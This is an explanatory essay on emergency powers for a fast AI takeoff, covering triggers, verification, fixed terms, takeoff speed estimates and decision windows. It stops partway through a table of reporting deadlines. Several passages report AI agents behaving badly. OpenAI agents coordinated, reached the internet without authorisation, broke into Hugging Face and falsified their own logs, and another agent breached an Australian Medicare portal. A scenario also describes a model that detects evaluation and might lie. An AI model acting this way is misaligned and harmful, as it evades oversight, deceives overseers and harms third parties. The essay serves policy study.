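# Speed and verification in emergency powers for a fast AI takeoff

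## Emergency clauses and the problem of speed

An *emergency clause* is a rule that grants extra powers, or suspends ordinary limits, when a stated condition holds. The Constitutional Design Group's *State of Emergency* (2011), a report for people who draft constitutions, draws on 640 constitutions, 82% of which have provisions for declaring an emergency. A declaration usually suspends some individual rights and moves power from parliament and the courts to the executive, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. Governments use these powers often. At least 125 declared a state of emergency on health grounds during the COVID pandemic.

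Legislators have begun to write emergency clauses for artificial intelligence, and two bills containing them reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four cosponsors (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a dangerous AI model. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Lieu wants it passed between the November election and the start of the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

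Older emergency law developed in response to wars, riots and natural disasters, which many people can see for themselves. A dangerous jump in AI capability might be visible only inside one company and might be over before anyone outside could check it.

### The parts of an emergency clause

Suppose a parliament passes a rule that lets the technology minister halt every large training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) in the country for 30 days. The minister can do this only if a training run produces a model that can do most AI research without human help, and a national testing institute must first confirm that the model can do so. The halt ends on day 30 unless parliament votes to renew it, and companies can challenge it in court in the meantime.

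The *trigger* is the condition that brings the clause into force, here the model's ability to do research unaided. Constitutional triggers are often loose. The Constitutional Design Group found that, among constitutions with emergency provisions, 56% accept war or aggression as a trigger, 46% accept a threat to internal security and 33% accept some form of general danger. The two AI bills are more exact. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes that bill's trigger as a "present or impending" risk that a model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, by one of several listed routes, such as helping someone build a weapon or evading its developer's control. The Kill Switch bill applies only after an incident, such as ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or a system's interference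 with an instruction to shut it down. Investigators can check a past incident against records, but an impending risk is a forecast, and honest experts can disagree about it even when they have the same test results.

The *declarer* is the person or body that announces that the trigger has been met, in this case the minister. The head of state has this role in 67% of the constitutions with emergency provisions. The *verifier* is a body independent of the declarer that checks the claim. Many real clauses have no verifier. About half of the constitutions with emergency provisions either require no approval for a declaration or do not specify who gives it. Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security both finds that an incident has occurred and issues the order, after consulting two other officials of the same administration.

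The FRONTIER Act does have verifiers. The largest developers must hire licensed independent organisations to assess them continuously, and an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the Secretary can act without these organisations, and the summary describes no power for them to block an order they think is mistaken. They are also not fully independent of the Secretary, who appoints the officer who licenses them.

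The minister in the example can halt large training runs and do nothing else. This power is a *fixed-term grant*, which means it ends on a set date, here after 30 days, unless someone renews it.

The last element is review, where a small drafting choice, the *default*, has large effects. The default determines whether a measure lapses or continues if the reviewing body does nothing. In the invented clause, the halt ends if parliament does not vote. The Kill Switch bill has the opposite default. A company may petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while it waits, and no answer within five days counts as a refusal. The order has no end date, though the company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

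Drafters seem to put more thought into how to stop an AI system than into when to let it resume. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained when operation may resume. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left even the first steps of a shutdown unclear, including who orders it and what it shuts off.

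### The invented emergency and the endless one

Independent verification and fixed terms are the usual safeguards because they guard against two different abuses.

Verification guards against invented emergencies, in which someone declares a danger that does not exist in order to gain emergency powers. Justice Robert Jackson, in a 1952 Supreme Court opinion quoted in Just Security's *Reforming Emergency Powers* (2020), suspected that the framers of the US Constitution left out emergency powers because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." Congress later granted them by statute. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define "national emergency", and the president can unlock standby powers in more than 120 provisions of law by publishing a proclamation and sending it to Congress. Just Security's main example of abuse is President Trump's declaration of an emergency to fund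 a border wall after Congress had expressly withheld the money. Whether this was abuse is open to dispute, but the statute did not require anyone to check that an emergency existed.

Fixed terms guard against emergency powers that remain after the danger has passed, even if the danger was real. The extreme case is *permanent emergency rule*, in which a government rules by powers that were granted as temporary but that no one can end in practice. *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of constitutional designs, concludes from the cases of France and Israel that designing a credible way to force an emergency to end is harder than declaring one.

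An expiry date does little to limit emergency powers if whoever declared the emergency can also renew it. A declaration under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976 lapses after one year, but the president may renew it indefinitely, and Congress can end it only by passing a law that the president signs or by overriding a veto. In 2020, 35 declared national emergencies were the legal basis for American sanctions programmes. The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would end a declaration after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

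The invented AI clause needs both the institute and the expiry date. Without the institute, a minister could halt the industry for 30 days on a false claim, then make another on day 31. A halt based on a correct finding in March could still be holding up training runs years later if it had no expiry date.

### When checking takes longer than the danger allows

A *fast takeoff* is a rise in AI capability so rapid that years of progress at the earlier pace happen in weeks or months. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which AI systems good enough to do AI research help build better systems, which then do the research even faster.

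*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a scenario of this kind to test how well the US government would cope. An AI company's older system has made its research two or three times faster, and early estimates suggest its new system will make it ten times faster. Under competitive pressure, the company hands much of its research to the new system, and progress accelerates until nobody controls it. Estimates of how fast a real takeoff would go vary widely, but if progress were ten times faster than usual, a year's worth would take about five weeks.

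The *decision window* runs from the first usable sign of danger to the last moment when a response would still work. The *verification lag* is the time between an event and an independent finding about it that is firm enough to act on. Suppose the first sign appears on the day of the event, the window is ten days, and the testing institute needs three weeks. The minister in the example then gets permission to halt training eleven days too late for a halt to help, however good the institute's work is.

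*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how easily a schedule designed for ordinary times can end up in this position. It requires verifiers to deliver assessment reports at least every six months. At ten times the normal pace, five years of progress would happen in that time. The bill's faster channel, the 72-hour referral, starts only after a verifier has reached a conclusion, and reaching one may be the slow part. In the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the new system can tell when it is being evaluated, and the evaluators do not believe they could detect a lie.

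Dropping the check and letting the minister act alone would be faster, but it would give the power to whoever declares an emergency first. On day one, a minister with alarming test results and a minister with a political motive can issue the same announcement, and nobody outside can tell them apart. Secrecy makes this worse, because the evidence is in a company's internal systems and whoever made the declaration can cite security as a reason not to show it.

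### Two faster designs

One way to save time is to act first and check afterward. Under *provisional self-declaration*, the declarer may act at once on its own finding, subject to later confirmation through *after-the-fact review*, in which a different body must check the emergency measure already in force. In the invented example, the minister would halt training on day one and the institute would report while the halt was running. In the FRONTIER Act's version, the Secretary of Commerce may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The order expires after 45 days, and the developer can demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes something similar. The government could intervene when an imminent threat outruns the safety standards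 in force, subject to prompt court review.

The other way is to make the decision before the emergency. A *pre-delegated automatic response* is a measure authorised in advance that starts when a set condition is met, without a fresh political decision. Parliament would debate the condition and the response without the pressure of a crisis, then write both into law. For example, if a model passed a specified test of research ability, operators of large computing clusters would have to halt training that day, without waiting for an announcement from the minister. Wasil and colleagues go part of the way when they recommend that governments fix "red-lines" or "triggers" for putting emergency plans into action, but an official might still have to activate such a plan.

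### Is it real, is it proportionate, and who gains?

Arguments about emergency powers over AI tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether the danger is real. This is a question of fact, and in the invented example the testing institute can answer it by checking whether the model does research unaided. The second is whether the response is proportionate. The minister might halt twenty companies when only one has a dangerous model. Engineers can say what a narrower order would miss, but somebody has to weigh that against the harm done by the wider one, and a laboratory has no special authority to do so. The Kill Switch bill has the Secretary make both judgements, first determining that an incident has occurred and then choosing an action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of it.

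Emergency powers can benefit some parties more than others even when the danger is real and the response is measured. A halt on all large training runs keeps the companies in the order they were in when it began. If the minister can grant exemptions, an exempted company pulls ahead. If the government has its own AI project and the clause does not cover it, the halt gives that project a 30-day lead. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the government's own lawful use of a model apparently cannot trigger the clause.

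None of these answers follows from the others, and legal authority is a separate question. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models in June 2026, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the authority plausible and the facts unclear. Confusing these questions does the most harm when people treat proof of the danger as proof of everything else. An institute's finding that a model is dangerous supports doing something about the model, but it doesn't show that a particular minister should do it with a particular set of powers.

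### Powers to stop AI work and powers to take it over

Who gains from an emergency clause depends heavily on the kind of power it grants. A *stop-only power* lets its holder halt or limit AI activity but gives no right to use or build AI. A takeover power also lets its holder operate what it takes over. Older emergency law often grants the power to shut something down together with the power to run it. Just Security notes that the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over or shut down radio communications in a national emergency. A Philippine constitutional provision in the Constitutional Design Group's collection allows the state to "temporarily take over or direct" private utilities and businesses affected with the public interest.

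With AI, shutting down a data centre is very different from taking it over. A minister who takes it over can use the model that caused the alarm, perhaps the most capable in existence, while ordinary limits on government are suspended. That minister also has a reason to want the emergency to continue.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary stop-only powers, to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Kill Switch bill mostly does the same, and lists stopping a system from running, cutting off its users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. But the Secretary's order "may include" those actions, and on a plain reading that wording allows others too.

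Stop-only powers can also fail to cover the dangerous system. The invented clause halts training, but a model that already exists needs no more training to be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. A model that automates AI research could keep improving algorithms during a training halt. The Kill Switch bill does cover running systems, but only those of companies that offer them to outside customers and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It seems not to cover a new model used only inside a laboratory, where a fast takeoff would most likely begin.

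Closing these gaps makes a stop-only power much bigger. To stop every running copy of a model, a government needs to know which hardware the copies are on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system stays within data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. An order wide enough to cover a system that has spread this far could switch off services that hospitals and banks depend on. The threat of such an order would give whoever held the power considerable leverage over the companies that run those services, even if they had no right to use any model.

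## How fast AI capabilities could jump

A power this broad is hard to justify unless the danger could develop faster than ordinary procedures can respond. The case for faster emergency clauses assumes that AI capabilities could jump within weeks, and recent research partly supports that assumption. On central estimates, such a jump is possible, but it would come at the end of a longer acceleration that people inside an AI company could see.

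### Speed inside a laboratory and speed outside it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff would leave no time to build new political systems, though people could still use the ones they had. A jump over weeks or months falls between his fast and moderate cases, so laws passed beforehand could still matter.

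AI capabilities could grow quickly inside a laboratory without changing the outside world as quickly. Software can improve as fast as someone can write and test it, but a new drug or weapon also needs physical experiments, materials and factories. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 time units when tests were quick, as in software, and in 902 when each test took 100 times as long. The gap mostly reflects the test times Luuk chose, but the simulation shows that better guesses cannot make up for slow tests.

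Luuk concedes that trial and error is much faster in purely digital domains, such as hacking, than in those that require physical work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that attack and defence can move at different speeds. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

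An emergency clause has to keep up with the growth of AI capabilities inside the laboratory, because by the time effects show up in the economy or in hospitals, the model that caused them may be several generations old.

### AI systems that build their successors

Chan and colleagues treat the feedback loop as a growing research workforce, since each better AI system adds labour for building the next one. They focus on software because a company can deploy an improved model almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture.

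OpenAI's computing power alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate starts from the roughly ten trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that OpenAI could generate per day. It divides that by 500,000, which is about how many tokens models used on one research benchmark for tasks with a limit of one human working day. It assumes that AI systems with expert research skills would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

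More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries go first. The standard way to weigh labour against difficulty comes from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software quality = E^λ / A^β

Here A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much a model can do with a given amount of computing, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The outcome then depends on the *returns to research effort*, r, which is λ divided by β.

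If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows. Full automation may still be valuable, but it does not cause an explosion. For example, if λ is 0.8, β is 1, and software quality takes 4.5 months to double at first, roughly its recent rate, then each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes almost 16 months.

If r equals 1, the two effects cancel out. Growth is still exponential, but every doubling takes 4.5 months, however many AI researchers there are.

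If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last until r falls to 1 or something else slows progress. r must fall eventually because computers have physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in historical data from three subfields of AI research. Averaging over the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. With these values, progress is ten times as fast as today about 17 months after full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

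The same formula gives the points along the way:

| Pace of progress, compared with today | Months since full automation | Months left until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 17 |
| 2× | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 3× | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 5× | 15 | 2 |
| 10× | 17 | 0 |

Warning signs precede the jump that worries people. By the time AI advances as much in five weeks as it now does in a year, software quality has already doubled eight or nine times, which would take about three years at today's pace. A legislature could set emergency powers to trigger when the pace of progress doubles, which would leave seven months before the jump.

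These dates are much less certain than the table suggests. With β held near 1, progress would reach the tenfold pace about two and a half years after full automation if r is 1.2, and about nine months after if r is 1.9. The 90% ranges for r in the three subfields are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which there would be no explosion.

The calculation also assumes that progress still runs at today's pace when full automation arrives, but a company that replaced thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions might speed up at once. If the pace were already three times today's by then, the tenfold mark would be four and a half months away. The acceleration that was meant to serve as a warning would have happened before full automation, so a trigger that waited for full automation would miss it.

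### What could slow the loop

The calculation leaves out several bottlenecks. Computing power may be the most important, because researchers need it to run the experiments that test their ideas. According to work that Chan and colleagues cite, a software-driven explosion is impossible if those experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but they may learn little from a small experiment about a method that works only in big models.

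The estimates of r may also be too high for a period in which research labour grows explosively but the stock of chips barely grows. The historical data come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from those chips. Other errors bias the estimates downward. For example, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training.

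Data limits progress more in some fields than in others. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI agent can change some code, run it and measure the result. Biology suits it less, which is another reason to expect a jump inside AI labs before one outside them.

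Even a few tasks that are hard to automate could limit how much AI speeds up AI development. Suppose a tenth of the work on each new model has to happen at human speed, and nobody can do it in parallel with the rest. Even if AI did the other nine tenths instantly, the project would go only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues report that sufficiently fast automation of both hardware and software research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will stay difficult.

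Long training runs bear most directly on whether a jump could happen in weeks. A frontier training run can take three months or more, but in the central calculation the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. A doubling can't happen that quickly if every improvement has to wait for a new training run.

Ord (2026) analyses such delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Real improvement comes in steps, each of which takes a *generation time*, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. Most models of an intelligence explosion instead treat improvement as continuous, and with r above 1 their equations reach infinite capability at a finite date. Ord proves that this can happen with discrete steps only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to stay finite. If the first step takes a year, the next six months and the next three months,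 infinitely many steps fit into two years. If every step takes at least a month, at most 24 fit, and growth stays finite no matter how much each step adds.

Growth can be faster than exponential even if each generation of models takes a fixed time to develop, and Ord regards this as the default if the feedback is strong enough. If training runs took three months and progress were ten times as fast as today, each new model would be ahead of the last by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Someone who looked only at finished models would see no change for three months and then a large jump.

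A company can also improve a model through shorter loops, by fine-tuning it or improving its *harness*, the surrounding software that lets it use tools and work on long tasks. Both can raise capability without a new training run, though how far is unknown. A single big step could come from one training run, and a halt on training, like the minister's in the earlier example, would prevent it. A sustained jump over a few weeks would have to come mostly from the shorter loops, so the same halt would not prevent it.

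In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. AI researchers were divided when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

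### Evidence that progress is already speeding up

The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It also includes figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

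A company can automate a lot of its work without making much faster progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they had access to internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration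 to AI.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The benchmarks mostly use tasks with clear answers, and real research is messier. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

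The result was still enough to change some forecasts sharply. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its timelines "haven't changed much". Three months later, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

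All the forecasters in the group now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. This is close to full automation, where the 17-month calculation starts. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. If both happened in 2027, the jump would be much faster than the central calculation suggests. But these forecasts would be a poor trigger for emergency powers because they can change this much in three months.

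In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which falls short of the full automation that the 17-month calculation assumes.

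There are also reasons to expect slower progress. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents' performance as uneven. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, could easily be more than a decade away, but the interview took place four months before METR published its findings.

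A single new method can speed up AI progress without starting the feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models could have set off an emergency trigger based only on pace, so a sensible trigger would also measure the share of AI research that AI was doing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. They suggest that planners revisit their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of that research.

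On balance, the evidence makes a modest AI-driven speed-up at one company likely. It doesn't settle whether r is above 1, and it can't yet rule out that one of the bottlenecks will limit the gains. Better measurements may not come soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

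### How long the decision window would be

Working out the length of a decision window requires exact start and end points. A sign of danger is usable only once it reaches someone who can act on it, so a graph that stays on a company's server does not start the window for a government. The window closes before the point of no return, because carrying out the response takes time too:

decision window = (point of no return − time needed to carry out the response) − first usable sign

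The point of no return depends on the response. A halt on training is too late once a dangerous model has been trained, and a shutdown limited to data centres is too late once copies have spread elsewhere. The same crisis can therefore leave a long time for one measure and none for another.

The three cases below assume that the point of no return comes when the pace of progress has increased tenfold, and that a halt takes one week to carry out. Nobody knows where the real point lies. The cases use the central calculation, which applies only after AI has taken over all of the research, so today's estimated doubling at Anthropic does not start a seven-month countdown.

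In this scenario, AI progress speeds up gradually, and independent observers inside the laboratory report to the government as it happens. If they raise the alarm when the pace has doubled, the government has a little over seven months to act. If the measurements are so noisy that they wait for the pace to triple, it has about four months. If they wait for a fivefold pace, it has seven weeks, which is less time than METR's assessment took. Each delay looks prudent at the time, but together they use up most of the time available to act.

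Capabilities could also ramp up inside one laboratory, with outsiders learning of it late. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company was less sure and called it plausible that it had passed that factor, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

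METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models. Its staff had been inside the company since 12 August and could have raised an alarm sooner, but a government that relied on public findings would have waited the full 113 days. Subtracting that delay from the seven-month window leaves about three and a half months. If the warning sign is a fivefold pace, it would become public about two months after the window closes.

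A jump in capabilities might not be visible in public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single step. The acceleration became clear when METR added data on internal models.

In this scenario, nobody is measuring the pace of AI progress, and the first sign of a jump is an incident. The time left to act depends on when the incident happens, which is a matter of luck. If the pace has only doubled by then, the government has seven months, the same as a careful observer would have. If the pace has risen eightfold, it has about two weeks, and the halt takes one of them. If the incident is a model escaping onto computers that the authorities can't find, it is already too late for a shutdown limited to data centres.

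In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test coordinated with one another, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This warning came early enough to learn from, because OpenAI had not yet automated all its research. But officials who see only an incident cannot easily tell whether the warning is early or late, so the day after an attack they may not know whether they have seven months or one week left.

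A company can also lengthen the window by slowing itself down. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the training of its next model and announced a 14-day wait before using new models for AI self-improvement. Two weeks add little to a seven-month window, but at an eightfold pace they would double the time left, if the company kept to the wait even when its competitors did not.

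## How long independent verification takes

In the best-documented cases of 2026, outsiders took six to eleven weeks to check a claim or an incident involving AI. A check that long would finish in time if the warning came seven months ahead, but not if it came two weeks ahead.

### Where six weeks went

Verification begins when someone notices an event. They have to report it to a body that can check it, and that body has to get access to the models, records or staff it needs. It then tests the model or examines the records, interprets the results and issues a finding.

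The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best case for timing these stages because OpenAI and the outside investigators both published dated accounts. OpenAI's is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

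| Stage | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The attack on Hugging Face ends on 13 July, and a security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate on 19 July | 6 |
| Reporting | OpenAI discloses its models' role on 21 July | 2 |
| Gaining access | OpenAI and the investigators agree terms on 29 July | 8 |
| Testing and interpreting | The investigators submit a nearly final report on 19 August | 21 |
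| Issuing a finding | OpenAI requests redactions and edits, and the report comes out on 26 August | 7 |
| Total | | 44 |

Six days is a generous count for noticing, because OpenAI says one of its teams had seen agents passing messages through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet in late May, almost eight weeks before the alert. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what that team had seen. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

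As a condition of access, the investigators agreed to answer only seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check whether the agents had used the same channel to attack anyone else. A minister deciding whether to halt AI training would probably have asked about other targets first.

The investigators spent only six of the 21 days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits. They finished a first draft on 1 August, three days after gaining access, but warned in it that they could not draw confident conclusions. Checks after the second visit showed that their records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set for the third visit, and the investigators learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own logs. A government that insisted on an answer by 1 August would have received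 one that did not mention the falsified logs.

Editing and redaction for publication took up most of the last week. A verifier reporting confidentially to a minister could skip much of this work, but the company would still need a chance to correct factual errors.

### What the verifier has to establish

How long verification takes also depends on how clearly the trigger for an emergency response is defined. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should set off an emergency response. Without a threshold, a verifier has to decide what counts as an emergency while also checking whether one exists.

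A trigger might depend on a model's capabilities. If a suitable test exists and the verifier has the model, confirming that the model has a capability can be quick, because one clear success is enough. Showing that it lacks the capability takes much longer, because a better prompt or better tools might have changed the result, and models may behave differently when they are tested. A testing institute could therefore confirm an alarm in days but need months to conclude that a model lacks the capability.

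On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, came out 65 days later, on 11 June. It put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting weaknesses, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

Some earlier comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They either used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, or relied on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. A verifier working to a ten-day deadline in April could have made either mistake and told the government that nothing unusual had happened.

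Epoch AI could not determine whether the model was also much better at finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for people to look for vulnerabilities, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. To separate the two causes, someone would have had to run older models on the same software with the same budget. More time with the same public data would not have been enough.

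Direct access helps with part of this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model directly and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it a step up from earlier models. AISI had been building such tests since 2023, so it had earlier work to draw on when it needed to check the claim.

A trigger based on the pace of AI research is slower to check, because a pace can only be measured over time. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much that company had sped up. Company data and independent data can also show different trends. IFP, a think tank in Washington, notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested faster growth in capabilities after its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up as of August. To tell whether AI is driving a speed-up, a verifier would also need to know how a company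 divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI researchers, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies mostly keep such figures private. A verifier that had already collected them every month for two years could spot a change quickly, but one that started on the day of the alarm would have no earlier figures to compare them with.

The basic facts of an incident are easier to verify. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in one day after its own alert, but working out how they did it and what else they had touched took weeks. A trigger that requires only that an AI system has broken into another company's computers could be confirmed almost at once, but one that requires proof that the developer has lost control of the system would take longer.

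A verifier may also have to check whether companies are obeying a halt. If the order is to switch off a whole data centre, an inspector can tell from its electricity use within hours whether the company has complied. An order to stop training while continuing to serve customers is harder to check because the same chips can do both jobs. Neither method would reveal data centres that had not been declared.

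The tools for verification between countries mostly don't exist yet. IFP thinks a government could enforce rules on companies at home without new technology, by threatening legal action. For international agreements, it wants a consortium to develop ways of checking AI hardware, with test sites, prizes and one data centre built to be fully verifiable. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. The layers are meant to back one another up, so that cheating would require defeating several at once. Many of the devices still have to be built and tested against people trying to fool them. Whistleblowers need no new hardware, but nobody can plan when they will come forward.

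### Legal deadlines for reporting

Verification cannot start until the verifier hears about the problem. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed non-public files. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Government of Australia dates the incident to 18 June. The government learned of it in September and announced it on 24 September, 98 days after the breach.

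Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI may not deserve all the blame, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were under suspicion by the time the public heard about the breach.

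Laws in California and New York set deadlines for companies to report serious AI incidents. So does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they are meeting their duties under the EU AI Act.

| Rule | Time allowed for a first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
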